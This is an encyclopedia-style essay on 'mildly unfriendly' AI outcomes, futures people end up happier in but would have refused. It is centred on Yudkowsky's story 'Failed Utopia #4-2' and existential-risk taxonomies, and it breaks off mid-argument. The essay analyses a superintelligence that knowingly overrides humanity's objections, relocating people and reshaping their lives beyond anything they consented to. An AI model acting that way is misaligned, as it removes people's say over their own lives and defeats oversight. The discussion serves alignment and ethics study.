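# Mildly unfriendly AI outcomes: futures in which people end up happier but would have refused them beforehand

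## The idea, and the story that introduced it

A mildly unfriendly AI outcome is a future created by an artificial intelligence in which people are better off by their own later standards, but which they would have refused beforehand had they known the truth about it. Humanity survives and does not live under tyranny, and people may be healthier, safer and happier than anyone alive today. The outcome counts as "unfriendly" because an AI with great power over the world put people in a future they would have refused.

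The standard example is "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 21 January 2009 on a blog about human reasoning. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who was among the first to argue at length that a very capable AI could do enormous damage without malice. Nearly everyone survives in this story, which is unusual for him.

### What happens in the story

Stephen Grass, a married man with a daughter, wakes in a stone cell where gravity is too weak. His scars have faded, a fingertip he lost long ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is missing. An impossibly beautiful woman is crying in the corner. Then a withered figure appears, through which the AI explains what it has done.

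The explanation takes the form of a fairy tale about a fool and a genie. A programmer secretly raised an AI over several years and gave it the single goal that people should be happy, because he thought this covered every other wish. He taught it the usual wisdom, that unearned money is bad for people, hard work is good for them, and love outlasts possessions. The young AI asked about other methods it had thought of, such as drugs, pleasant lies, or lives arranged from outside. So he built it never to want to lie, to arrange people's lives like that, or, above all, to tamper with a human mind or personality. He gave it 107 precautions and believed he was being very careful. Then, sooner than he expected, the AI made itself vastly more capable over about three hours and acted.

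Most people would welcome much of what the AI did. It reversed ageing permanently. It put guards in the air that prevent lethal violence, and it enabled bodies to heal any lesser injury. People can thrive on cake and cookies, and the AI made their bodies capable of more pleasure without altering their minds. They have no industry, fast travel or long-distance communication, so they will have to rebuild science and technology themselves, but the climate is mild and food is easy to gather.

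The AI admits that the last item on the list will make Stephen unhappy for a while. It tells him that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but never as happy as they could be, because each sex is too different from what the other wants. Closing that gap would require altering their minds, which the precautions forbid. So the AI has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to another world (Venus, judging by Yudkowsky's later comments), and has created new partners for both. It calls the men's partners verthandi. They are conscious people with feelings, and the woman in the cell is one of them, created five minutes ago. The AI predicts that the divided species will be considerably happier "starting around a week from now".

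Stephen says that he doesn't want this. The AI answers that it understands. It can predict every argument he will make, and it knows exactly how people would have wanted it built if they had foreseen the consequences, but its programmer did not build it to care about that. The programmer's precautions don't stop it when Stephen objects, either. He knew that people are sometimes wrong about what will make them happy, so he left "people object" off the list. The AI adds that Stephen himself is not mistaken in any real sense. It doesn't claim to understand his values better than he does, but it wants him to be happy, against his will if need be.

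He asks the AI to die. One of the 107 precautions shuts it down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death, and the count is at 89.8% and rising. A moment later the AI is gone, but the rule doesn't undo anything it has done. Decades will pass before anyone can travel between the two worlds, and the AI has already told him that his wife will have found somebody else by then.

### Superintelligence, Friendly AI and goal specifications

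The AI in the story is a superintelligence, meaning a system that is far better than people at working out how to get a given result and then getting it. The word refers only to ability, so a superintelligence need not be wise or kind, or have any inner life.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals reliably produce what people value. Since about 2015, most researchers have said "aligned AI" instead. The capital F marks a technical sense, since a Friendly AI could be poor company and might not be conscious. The word "reliably" matters because whether an AI is Friendly depends on what one could have expected from its design, regardless of luck. Suppose an AI flips a fair coin, then wipes out humanity on heads or proves an important theorem on tails. It would be absurd to call that AI Friendly, even if the coin landed tails and no one was harmed.

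Any superintelligence that misses this standard is technically unfriendly, even if it misses by only a little. People who use the word generally mean a system that misses by a lot, typically one that kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky thought his own plot unlikely because, as he wrote in the comments under the story, most programmers as foolish as the one in it would just get everybody killed.

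A goal specification is whatever determines which outcomes an AI prefers. In the simplest version it is a rule that takes a description of a possible world and returns a number, and the AI picks the action that it expects to lead to the highest number. Researchers call such a rule a utility function. A reward function is its close relative in machine learning: it scores what an AI does during training, and the AI learns to act in ways that score higher. The specification in the story has two parts and looks roughly like this:

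> Choose the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of *H(w)* without breaking any of the precautions *C1*, …, *C107*.

Here *w* is the world that results from the action, and *H(w)* is how happy people are in it. "Expected value" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Stephen's objection appears nowhere in this line. The AI uses its accurate picture of what he wants to predict what he'll say and how long he will stay miserable. But neither *H* nor any of the *C*s gives the AI a reason to do something just because he wants it.

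The mistake was therefore made by whoever wrote the AI's rule, not by the AI. Suppose that a woman would rather live in a world with pie, but the rule gives a higher number to a world with cake. However many times the AI checks its working, it will find no error, because cake does come out ahead under that rule. The rule's author settled for one that was only close to what the woman wanted.

### The definition

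The phrase "mildly unfriendly" appears to come from a reader's comment under the story, which is the earliest traceable use of it for this kind of future. The comment describes an outcome in which people end up happy but which they would not have wanted beforehand. The reader added that an AI might bring this about by forcibly changing what people value, but that the AI in the story is subtler. It leaves Stephen's values as they are and creates a situation in which his wish for love will override his loyalty to Helen, although he would rank the loyalty higher. The commenter offered the phrase as a personal habit of thought, so it is a descriptive label rather than an established technical term.

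The story suggests four conditions:

- *People survive.* Stephen, Helen and their daughter are all alive and well.
- *They are better off by their own later standards.* Once they have settled in, they would judge that their lives have improved.
- *Truthfully informed, they would have refused.* Somebody could have laid the whole plan before them in advance, benefits included, and they would still have turned it down.
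- *The AI meant no harm.* It wanted people to be happy, and it took trouble over it.

An outcome is mildly unfriendly only if people end up better off by their later standards but would have refused it beforehand. If they would have accepted it, it is a good future brought about by an AI, and if they don't benefit, it is an ordinary harm. The people must also survive. This nearly follows from the benefit, because the dead cannot be better off by their later standards, but stating it separately makes clear that an AI could not meet the definition by killing everyone and replacing them with happy newcomers, whose contentment would do nothing for the people who died.

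The AI in these cases typically has good intentions, but the definition doesn't require them. It classifies futures, and the same future could come from an AI that wanted people to be happy, from one that made people happy while pursuing something else, or from a system to which the word "intention" hardly applies. Even in the story, the AI's intentions aren't clearly good. It wants everyone to be happy, but it knows that it is overriding their wishes and tells Stephen that it is evil.

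Two judgments conflict in such a case. The earlier judgment is what people think of a future before it happens, by the values they hold then. The later judgment is what the residents, the people living in that future, think of it by the values they hold by that time. Residents include anyone who came into existence through the change or after it, so the verthandi are residents just as Stephen is.

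One of the first readers to reply to the story proposed a better wish, for a future that the wisher, as they are now and with full information about it, would not regret having wished for. Another reader joked that a genie could grant this by removing the capacity for regret. That wouldn't quite work, because the wish refers to the regret of the person before the change, which the genie can't affect by editing them afterwards. Likewise, nothing that happens to Stephen on Mars can alter what he would have said on Earth.

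A refusal counts only if the person would still refuse knowing all the facts, including that the plan would make them happier. Someone who refuses only because they can't believe this is mistaken about a fact and would accept the plan once corrected. Stephen would still refuse, because he made promises to Helen that he would not willingly break, and a guarantee that he would be content without her doesn't change that.

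People can also be shocked by a future they wouldn't refuse. In his essay *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that even a successful future would disturb present-day people who landed in it without time to adapt, "because it is better". He had observed that people looking back over history see a move away from absurd conditions, such as everybody farming and women having no vote. A villager from the year 1300 might find a modern city appalling for months and still choose it once somebody had explained how it worked. If so, the villager's horror on the first day is weak evidence of whether the city is a mildly unfriendly outcome for them.

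The story's 89.8% figure counts people who asked for the AI's death in the first minutes after the change. It is decent evidence of how they would have judged the change beforehand only because they hadn't yet had time to adapt. A count taken a month later would measure something else. The later benefit is only a forecast, because Yudkowsky ends the story on the first night and readers never learn how anyone feels once the week is up. The AI can't lie, which gives its prediction some weight, but the story contains no later reports from the residents themselves to confirm it.

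### Being happier, being better off, and approving

Suppose the forecast comes true. A year later, Stephen is in good spirits, loves his new partner, and would say that his life is better than it used to be. He might also say, without contradicting himself, that the AI had no right to do what it did. How he feels, how he rates his life, and what he thinks of the AI's decision are separate matters. The definition requires only that residents judge themselves better off, so an outcome can meet it even if they never stop objecting to the AI's decision.

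The first resident Stephen meets shows the gap between benefiting from an outcome and being willing to choose it. The woman in the cell exists because of the AI's plan, and she shows some triumph as well as guilt when she tells him that he is no longer married. Yet she swears that she wouldn't have done this to anyone.

Philosophers disagree about what "better off" means, and their answers are usually sorted into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel any different as a result. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, improve a life in themselves, even if the person doesn't care for them.

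The programmer in the story was a hedonist of sorts, and if he was right, Stephen will clearly be better off within the month. A desire theorist has to ask which desires count, because Stephen wants his marriage back now but in a year may want the life he has by then. The AI has made sure that he can have that life. On an objective list theory, he gains youth, safety and a new love but loses his wife, his daughter and every woman he has ever been friends with, and whether he is better off overall depends on the list.

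The phrase "by their own later standards" means that the condition holds if the residents judge that their lives have improved, whichever of the three accounts of wellbeing they have in mind. We can therefore recognise a mildly unfriendly outcome without first settling what wellbeing is, although the residents' judgment could still be wrong.

### How readers took it

Yudkowsky wrote the story to illustrate an argument he had made a day earlier in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. That essay starts from a chat-room remark that living in a volcano lair with catgirls (made-to-order companions with no minds of their own) would vastly raise the standard of living for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses the joke as a minimum standard for visions of the future. He writes that anyone whose vision is less fun than the volcano lair should just go with the lair, and he thinks this rules out a surprising number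 of proposals. He then criticizes the lair by imagining men and women who each retreat to ideal companions and have nothing more to do with one another. The story presents a harder case because the verthandi are people, so nobody can object that Stephen will be living with a mindless companion.

Many readers defended the future in Yudkowsky's story, though he may have expected them to recoil from it. One asked whether the utopia had really failed or whether Yudkowsky was merely afraid of anything strange, and called it an epic improvement on the present. Another agreed and had trouble finding any reason to prefer the world as it is. Several pointed out that it was better than the average human life, counting the very poor, and certainly better than extinction. One reader suggested the word "mehtopia", which Yudkowsky liked, for a future much better than today's world and much worse than it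 could have been.

Yudkowsky did not much like the defence. He wondered in the comments how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected contrarianism, and thought the same readers might have attacked the story if he had called it "Successful Utopia". He also wondered whether women would have been as relaxed about a version told from Helen's side. One reader's simpler explanation was that people will settle for a world that meets their main needs, as Stephen's does, rather than hold out for the best possible one. Yudkowsky then conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped the present world for the one in the story, because people are dying now and the swap would leave more time for a second attempt at Friendly AI.

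The story is hard to judge partly because it combines several changes. It ties the separation of the sexes to the end of ageing, so a reader who accepts the whole outcome may do so only to avoid dying. Years later another reader tried to separate these changes with two variations. In one, the AI creates no new people. It works out that everyone would be happier with some other human being, breaks up all existing couples, re-matches them, and keeps the former partners on different planets. In the other, it breaks up all the couples and then wireheads everyone, producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, because it calculates that the pleasure outweighs the loss. Someone who accepts the original story but rejects wireheading has to explain what a verthandi provides besides pleasure. Love, conversation, and somebody else's good to care about are reasonable answers, but each implies that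 happiness was not all that made the new life acceptable.

One commenter described the change using a distinction from economics. It may be a large Kaldor–Hicks improvement among human values, meaning that the gains could in principle compensate for the losses. It isn't a Pareto improvement, which would require some values to be better satisfied and none to be less satisfied. This describes the appeal fairly, but nothing actually compensates for the losses. Stephen's later contentment comes after his promise to Helen has gone and doesn't compensate for it.

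A reader who cared little for romance reframed the offer in terms of friendship. They would meet more interesting people and have better conversations, but would have to give up their present friends for good. This reader would probably have declined, and would have felt a lot of regret if forced to accept, but a year later might not have thought it such a bad thing. The same person would refuse the change beforehand and guesses that they might not mind it afterward. This conflict can arise without a superintelligence.

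Another reader asked why a separation of a few decades was so terrible for people who no longer age. Someone replied that this was the most horrifying part, because by the time the two halves of humanity could meet again, they would be too happy to want to.

The story drew a different criticism in 2013 from a reader in a group working through Yudkowsky's old posts in order. The reader complained that it appears to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that men and women have no use for each other outside romance. Even a five-year-old, the reader argued, would have asked about friends who are girls, yet Stephen never mentions a female colleague or teammate, and the superintelligence never addresses the point despite its powers of prediction. Defenders answered that the scene lasts perhaps ten minutes, that Stephen is in shock throughout, and that Yudkowsky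 meant the AI to be wrong about what people need.

That is a decent defence of the author's intentions but a weaker defence of the story as an example, because the complaint bears on whether people would really end up better off. A woman commenting on the original post wrote that she expected to go on missing her father for decades, whatever company she had on Venus, and that it would take a remarkable partner to outdo all of her boyfriends. When somebody else asked how 90% of humanity could want the AI dead, given that only the happily married seemed to lose by the change, the answer was friends and family. If those ties make up a large share of what is good in people's lives, a forecast of greater happiness within a week is hard to believe. The separated worlds might then be worse even by the residents' own standards, which would make them plainly bad rather than mildly unfriendly. Yudkowsky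 stipulates that they are better, and one can accept this for the purpose of studying the concept, but not as a finding about human beings.

Readers still disagree about how to classify the story. A much later post, *my favorite depiction of utopia*, includes it in a list of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds, along with the Culture and *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Some of the disagreement arises because people judge the story's world by different standards. *No Easy Eutopia*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, helps distinguish two of them. It defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. Because futures of near-zero value add almost nothing to the total, the expected value of the future is roughly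 Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. Readers who praised the story's world were largely comparing it with extinction or with the present, while Yudkowsky was comparing it with the best that so much power could have achieved. Neither comparison settles whether an outcome is mildly unfriendly, because that depends on whether people would have refused it beforehand. People might refuse a very valuable future or freely choose a disappointing one.

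The enthusiasts in the comments also show that not everyone would refuse such a future. Someone lonely or dying might accept Stephen's new life immediately, and for them the AI's arrival is good news. Calling a whole future mildly unfriendly is therefore shorthand for one that most people would have refused.

Whether the outcome seems acceptable also depends on the alternative. Yudkowsky would press a button that replaced the present world with the story's, and nearly everyone would choose the story's world over extinction. But the AI in the story could also have ended ageing and violence while leaving marriages intact. Stephen's complaint is easiest to understand when compared with that option, since he objects to losing Helen but not to having his finger restored.

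## How it differs from extinction, dystopia and forced changes of values

Stephen Grass refuses his new life on the first night, but the AI forecasts that he will soon be happier in it, so his earlier and later judgments conflict. Each judgment could be favorable or unfavorable, which gives four kinds of future. In the table below, the rows show what people would say beforehand if they knew the truth, and the columns show how residents rate their lives once they have settled in. "Approve" means only that they judge their lives to have improved, whatever they think of the AI's decision.

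| | Residents later approve | Residents later reject |
|---|---|---|
| People would have accepted it | A good future: an AI ends ageing for everyone who wants that, and they are glad of it | A regretted choice: a devout community asks an AI to enforce its religious law for ever, and its grandchildren, who no longer believe, are miserable under it |
| People would have refused it | A mildly unfriendly outcome: Stephen's new life on Mars, if the AI's forecast is right | Ordinary oppression: an AI runs a police state that people dread beforehand and hate once they live in it |

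Extinction doesn't fit in the table because nobody would be left to make the later judgment. People who refuse an AI's plan to kill everyone don't have to weigh their refusal against how content they would be a year later. Oppression normally belongs in the lower right cell, where people judge the future to be bad both beforehand and afterward.

Forced changes of values are harder to distinguish from mildly unfriendly outcomes. Suppose an AI rewires everyone's brain so that they love whatever world it puts them in. They would have refused this beforehand and they approve of it afterwards, so it belongs in the same cell as Stephen's life on Mars and also fits the wording of the definition. To tell the two apart, we have to know how the residents came to approve.

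### Existential risks and AI catastrophes

The best-known classifications of disasters sort futures mainly by how much is lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided these risks into four classes. A bang is a fairly sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, which is roughly a civilization whose members have abilities far beyond ours. In a shriek, humanity gets that far but achieves only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually evolves until the things we value have disappeared or nearly disappeared.

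Bostrom lists a badly programmed AI in two of these classes. One of his bangs is a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One of his shrieks is a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out the faulty goals somebody gave it by mistake. The AI in Yudkowsky's story looks like the flawed superintelligence, and a world it governed forever might well be a shriek.

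A future can be mildly unfriendly without being an existential catastrophe. Stephen's world probably isn't an existential catastrophe, because the AI no longer exists. The people there still have their own minds, can rebuild science, and will be able to travel between the two planets in a few decades. Their potential is intact unless they become too contented to use it.

Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, many people alive today would very much like not to die, and to have the chance of becoming posthuman. If that makes up a large part of what is desirable, then a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would have died before it happened. Bostrom says this "if" is loaded with a profound problem about value, which he leaves unresolved.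 People born after the transition would have no complaint, so the judgment depends heavily on whose wishes we count. *Existential risk*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, calls shrieks a mainly undefined category for the same reason, though it too mentions a flawed Friendly AI when discussing them.

In Bostrom's revised scheme of 2013, the nearest class is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. The word "irremediably" makes permanence part of the class, as it was part of the 2002 definition of existential risk. Under either scheme, two futures that lose the same amount of value are equally bad, even if people would have wanted one and refused the other.

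Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* doesn't cover mildly unfriendly outcomes either. It sorts dozens of scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause the catastrophe, from human error or terrorism to a conflict between two AIs. It counts only human extinction and the end of civilization as catastrophes, and it explicitly leaves out the "distortion of human values".

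The nearest column in their table is "wrongly aligned AI", in which an AI misinterprets what people value. Their example is an AI told to maximize happiness that covers the universe with smiley faces. The goal of the AI in Yudkowsky's story is wrong in much the same way, because in both cases somebody settled for a substitute for what people want. But the substitute in the story is close enough that billions of people remain alive and cheerful, whereas nobody is left to be happy in a universe covered with smiley faces.

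Turchin and Denkenberger also mention an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which predicts something that looks good but is in fact bad. People accept the plan only because they are misinformed. If they would have refused it knowing the truth, it belongs in the lower right cell of the table above with the other plain harms, not in the upper right cell with outcomes that people accept and later regret.

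### Desired dystopias

The nearest existing category comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Ord treats dystopias with no chance of recovery as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, summarizes his scheme and defines a dystopia as "a civilization devoid of most value".

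An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill them if they stopped. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want.

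Stephen's world would be a desired dystopia if it had lost most of its value for good and the residents had come to like it. But the two ideas differ, most clearly in the example that the EA Forum entry takes from Bostrom. People hand over more and more of their work and thinking to computer copies of human minds or to AI agents. Computers might turn out to be unable to be conscious, or consciousness might be possible in a computer but inefficient, so that agents without it outcompete those with it. Either way, the result could be a society far more intricate and intelligent than ours in which nobody feels anything.

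On most theories of wellbeing, a life can't go well for someone who has no experiences, so a society of such inhabitants leaves nobody better off than before and isn't a mildly unfriendly outcome. The inhabitants might still insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living, and they might vote for their society and defend it against critics. In that sense they desire it, but their approval counts as a later judgment only if they are conscious. Interviews wouldn't reveal that they have no experiences, since they would describe their lives exactly as contented people would.

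Ord's category also leaves out whether people would have accepted the future beforehand. Suppose the devout community from the table had descendants who stayed devout and were happy under the law their ancestors chose. On some views of value this would be a desired dystopia, because the law ruled out nearly everything else people could have done. But it belongs in the upper left cell, because the founders wanted it and the residents do too.

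An outcome can also be mildly unfriendly without losing most of what is valuable. Suppose the AI in the reader's variation re-matches every couple but leaves everyone on Earth and then shuts itself down. Most people in happy marriages would have refused, but after a few years most of them might be glad. Science, art, friendship and politics would go on much as before. It would be a terrible thing to do to people, but the resulting civilization would not have lost most of its value.

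### How residents come to approve

There are at least three ways people could come to approve of a future that they or their predecessors would have refused. They may adapt to it, others may bring them up to like it, or someone may edit their minds. All three can involve coercion, but the coercion begins at a different point in each.

In "Failed Utopia #4-2", the AI changes people's circumstances and they adapt. Its precautions prevent it from altering anyone's mind, so whatever Stephen comes to feel for his new partner will develop in the ordinary way. The coercion begins earlier, when the AI takes him to Mars, and continues for as long as he can't return.

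Suppose, on a smaller scale, that two parents dislike their daughter's fiancé and arrange for her to spend two years abroad, hoping that she will meet someone else. She does, and she is happy. Nobody tampered with her feelings, but her parents chose her circumstances because they could guess how her feelings would respond. Whether they coerced her depends on whether she could have stayed, however well the new relationship turned out. They didn't coerce her if they told her what they were hoping for and she went anyway, but they did if they took her passport.

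The AI does the same thing, but it predicts far more accurately what Stephen will come to want, so it can choose his future feelings by choosing his surroundings. This makes his adaptation seem less innocent than getting used to a new city. Still, Stephen keeps the memories and commitments that made him refuse. He can compare his new contentment with the promises he made to Helen, and he may decide that the promises mattered more.

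Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known depiction of a society that raises people to approve of it. A world state grows embryos in bottles and prepares each one for a particular caste. Nurses give electric shocks to low-caste babies who reach for books and flowers, so that they grow up disliking both. Recordings repeat lessons to sleeping children, and adults take a pleasant drug whenever they feel low. Most people like their lives. Bostrom lists the novel among his crunches, as an example of a stable world government that stops humanity from developing further. No AI is responsible for this society, so it isn't strictly a mildly unfriendly AI outcome, but an AI could build something like it.

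It is hard to say where the coercion lies in Huxley's Brave New World, because a typical adult there has never refused anything or held other values for the state to overrule. The people who did hold other values lived generations earlier, and the regime plainly coerced those who resisted. It first tried to impose the new order by killing them, and turned to conditioning when the rulers decided that force didn't work.

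The state coerces the babies by giving them electric shocks, but it could probably have got the same result with sweets. Every upbringing also shapes children before they can agree to it. Parents teach their children to like vegetables, fear traffic and tell the truth, and nobody considers this tyranny.

Huxley's state seems worse than an ordinary upbringing in two ways. It chooses people's desires to suit the jobs it needs done, whether or not those desires are good for them. It also tries to make them permanently unable to question the result. Parents who raise a child in their religion generally hope the child will keep it, but an adult can read other books and leave. In the novel, the few citizens who start asking questions are sent to remote islands. Exile may not be much of a punishment, since a ruler tells one of the exiles that the islands contain the most interesting people in the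 world. The state does a larger wrong to everyone else by making them unable to want to go.

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he said he wrote partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality, deals with direct editing. The crew of a human starship meets two alien species at an exploding star. The Babyeaters believe that eating their own conscious children is morally right. The Superhappies live in almost constant pleasure, exchange knowledge by having sex, and can't bear to leave other species in pain.

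In the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies propose a compromise between the values of all three species, in which everyone gets compensation for whatever they give up:

- The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children become conscious.
- Humans and Superhappies would adopt a version of the same practice, to compensate the Babyeaters. Both would have many extra infants and eat most of them at almost the last stage before consciousness.
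- Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour, learn to make art that humans like, and come to want more complicated pleasures, provided that their total pleasure didn't fall much.

The ship's commander, Akon, finds this almost unbelievably civilized. He points out that the humans had planned to force their own values on the Babyeaters and hadn't thought of compensating them. But when the ship's pilot flatly refuses the offer, a colleague says she doesn't think refusal is an option. The crew believes that the Superhappies think at least fifteen times as fast as people and could overtake any ship that fled. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to reject the plan, and they intend to impose it by force.

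The editing is coercive because the humans can't refuse it, and the Superhappies' compensation and good manners don't change that. The same kind of editing can be voluntary, as when the Superhappies offer to edit themselves or a person with chronic pain asks a surgeon to remove it. Even if Akon had been free to refuse, his consent would have been a problem, because he would have been agreeing on behalf of billions of people he hadn't asked. One reader suggested that the Superhappies should switch pain off by default but let anybody switch it back on. This would answer much of the objection, although someone who has forgotten what pain was for might never see a reason to switch it back on.

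Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending" of 4 February 2009, humanity accepts the bargain, according to the one-line summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*. In the "True Ending", the crew blows up the star of a human colony to cut off the Superhappies' only route to the rest of humanity. The colony's fifteen billion people get less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the children.

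Yudkowsky evidently meant the second ending to be the better one, but a fan wiki, All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, reports that one of the most common reactions was to prefer the first. It explains that Yudkowsky wanted readers to reject a life of mere pleasure, but made the Superhappies too attractive for that. They have friends, make discoveries and look forward to meeting strangers, so the usual reasons for pitying someone who only stimulates their own pleasure centres don't apply. Yudkowsky remarked in the comments that the Superhappies were about as nice as aliens could be while remaining opposed to human values, and that some of his readers had ended up agreeing with them.

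This is weak evidence about forced editing, for the same reason that readers' approval of Stephen's world was weak evidence about separating the sexes. The alternative was killing billions of people, so readers could think the bargain was an outrage and still prefer it. One reader wrote that being modified just didn't seem bad enough to justify so many deaths. The same reader doubted that anyone could cut pain and sorrow neatly out of a human brain, and thought those feelings connect to so much else that the result wouldn't be human at all. If that is right, people who accepted the bargain would be agreeing to a much bigger change than the one they were offered.

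Values can also change without anybody planning it. The humans in the novella have come to find nonconsensual sex acceptable, which disgusted many readers. A commenter under another chapter, *Interlude with the Confessor*, argued that the detail is there to show a human value that has already changed, so that readers can feel how abhorrent it would be to let the Superhappies change more of them. Another commenter had never found the Superhappies especially abhorrent. As far as the story tells us, no one had edited or conditioned the humans of that future, yet the readers would have refused to live by their values, so disliking where values end up is different from objecting to force.

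These differences are why it is useful to separate forced value change from the central cases of a mildly unfriendly outcome. Stephen's contentment still depends on what his life is like, and he would notice and complain if his new partner were cruel or the food ran out. But an AI that edits minds can make people approve of any world, even a bare room.

### When "mild" is the wrong word

"Mild" describes how far an AI has missed its target, compared with the usual fear that it will kill everyone. The change to people's lives can still be large. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that public debate tends to cluster around two kinds of risk, extinction and "mild" ones such as unemployment. Losing your marriage, your friends and your planet in one night is not mild in their sense.

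The word "mildly" also misleads when the harm itself produces the approval. At the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith loves Big Brother only because the state has tortured him into it. He might now say that his life has improved, but nobody would conclude that the state had wronged him only mildly. Editing a person's values can be painless, and so less cruel than torture, but it can turn refusal into approval just as effectively.

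Even a pleasant future can stop being mild if it is locked in, meaning that nobody living in it can change it. An AI might lock it in by guarding it forever, or the residents' own feelings could have the same effect. People who have adapted may not want to leave, people brought up to like their world may be unable to imagine another, and people with edited minds may be unable to want one.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a permanent state of affairs can be quite bad even if everyone enjoys it. *Better Futures* is a series of essays for Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, and includes *No Easy Eutopia*. MacAskill says that people asked to picture utopia may describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things we currently want. He calls this a common-sense utopia, and claims that the step from today's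 world to it might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures we could feasibly achieve.

The essays define a best feasible future as what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how they might go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that if it does, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as it could be.

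He works out what this implies, using exactly 80% for the chance that we survive and 10% for the value of a surviving future relative to the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80% of cases where we survive, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as large.

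These figures are illustrations, and MacAskill isn't sure that improving good futures should come first. He is much less confident that anyone knows how to do it, and he considers this doubt the strongest argument against his own position. *No Easy Eutopia* gives one reason why a world with no glaring flaws could be worth so little. The value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one of them lowers the total value. For example, a future that scored 80% on each of ten independent factors would have only about 11% of the best possible value (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

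This account of value is disputable. Someone might think that once people are healthy, free and fond of one another, the future has most of the value it could have. The essays' term for this sort of view is "easy eutopia". The disagreement makes a large difference to how we should judge a pleasant future that can't be changed.

Suppose an AI keeps 10 billion people on one planet, where their wellbeing is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The best feasible future would have 1,000 times as many people, spread over many planets, with wellbeing of 10. Both futures last a million years. If a future's value depends on average wellbeing, the first future has 9/10 of the best feasible value, just enough to count as a eutopia. If value depends on total wellbeing, the first future has 0.09% of the best feasible value, because at any given time it contains 90 billion units of wellbeing (10 billion × 9) and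 the best one contains 100 trillion (10 trillion × 10).

Now suppose instead that the AI's arrangement ends after 1,000 years and the best feasible future follows. The losses compare like this:

| What matters | Loss if the pleasant future lasts a million years | Loss if it ends after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing, averaged over the years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Total wellbeing | 99.91% | about 0.1% |

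If the pleasant future is permanent, it is a minor disappointment on the first view and an existential catastrophe on the second, even though the two views don't differ on how happy each resident is. The EA Forum entry makes a similar point about classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. A permanent world in which everybody lived like the most privileged people in today's richest countries could count as a dystopia on that theory, because it would fall so far short of a world designed to contain as much good experience as possible. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might find nothing wrong with it.

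If the pleasant future ends after 1,000 years, the loss is a thousand times smaller on both views, so nearly all of the loss in the permanent case comes from its permanence. Even someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing could call the 1,000-year version mild in terms of the total value of the future, though the people who live through it may have been badly wronged.

The example is also hard to classify in MacAskill's framework, because he counts a near-total loss of value as a failure to survive, even if nobody dies. A permanent future worth 0.09% of the best one is surely a near-total loss, so on the second view these 10 billion happy people haven't survived in his sense.

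These calculations would be the same if the residents had asked the AI for this future, because both views measure wellbeing and not whether people would have refused. MacAskill notes that he doesn't discuss whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. Much of Stephen's complaint is about process, so he could accept every number in the table and still object. Most people might happily accept the pleasant planet if an AI offered it. The outcome would then not be mildly unfriendly, but on the total view accepting it would still be one of the worst mistakes they could make.

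MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular future now, because we know so little about which futures are best. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral points of view, and careful, reflective ways of making major decisions. It would also keep many possible futures open. A pleasant future might qualify if its residents could still leave it, but not if an AI had made it permanent.

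## Whether being happier is enough

Many readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" thought that Stephen had little to complain about. A hedonist can turn that reaction into an argument:

1. Only experience makes a life go well or badly for the person who lives it.
2. The residents' experience is better than it would have been without the AI's plan.
3. So the outcome is an improvement, and the people who would have refused it were making a mistake.

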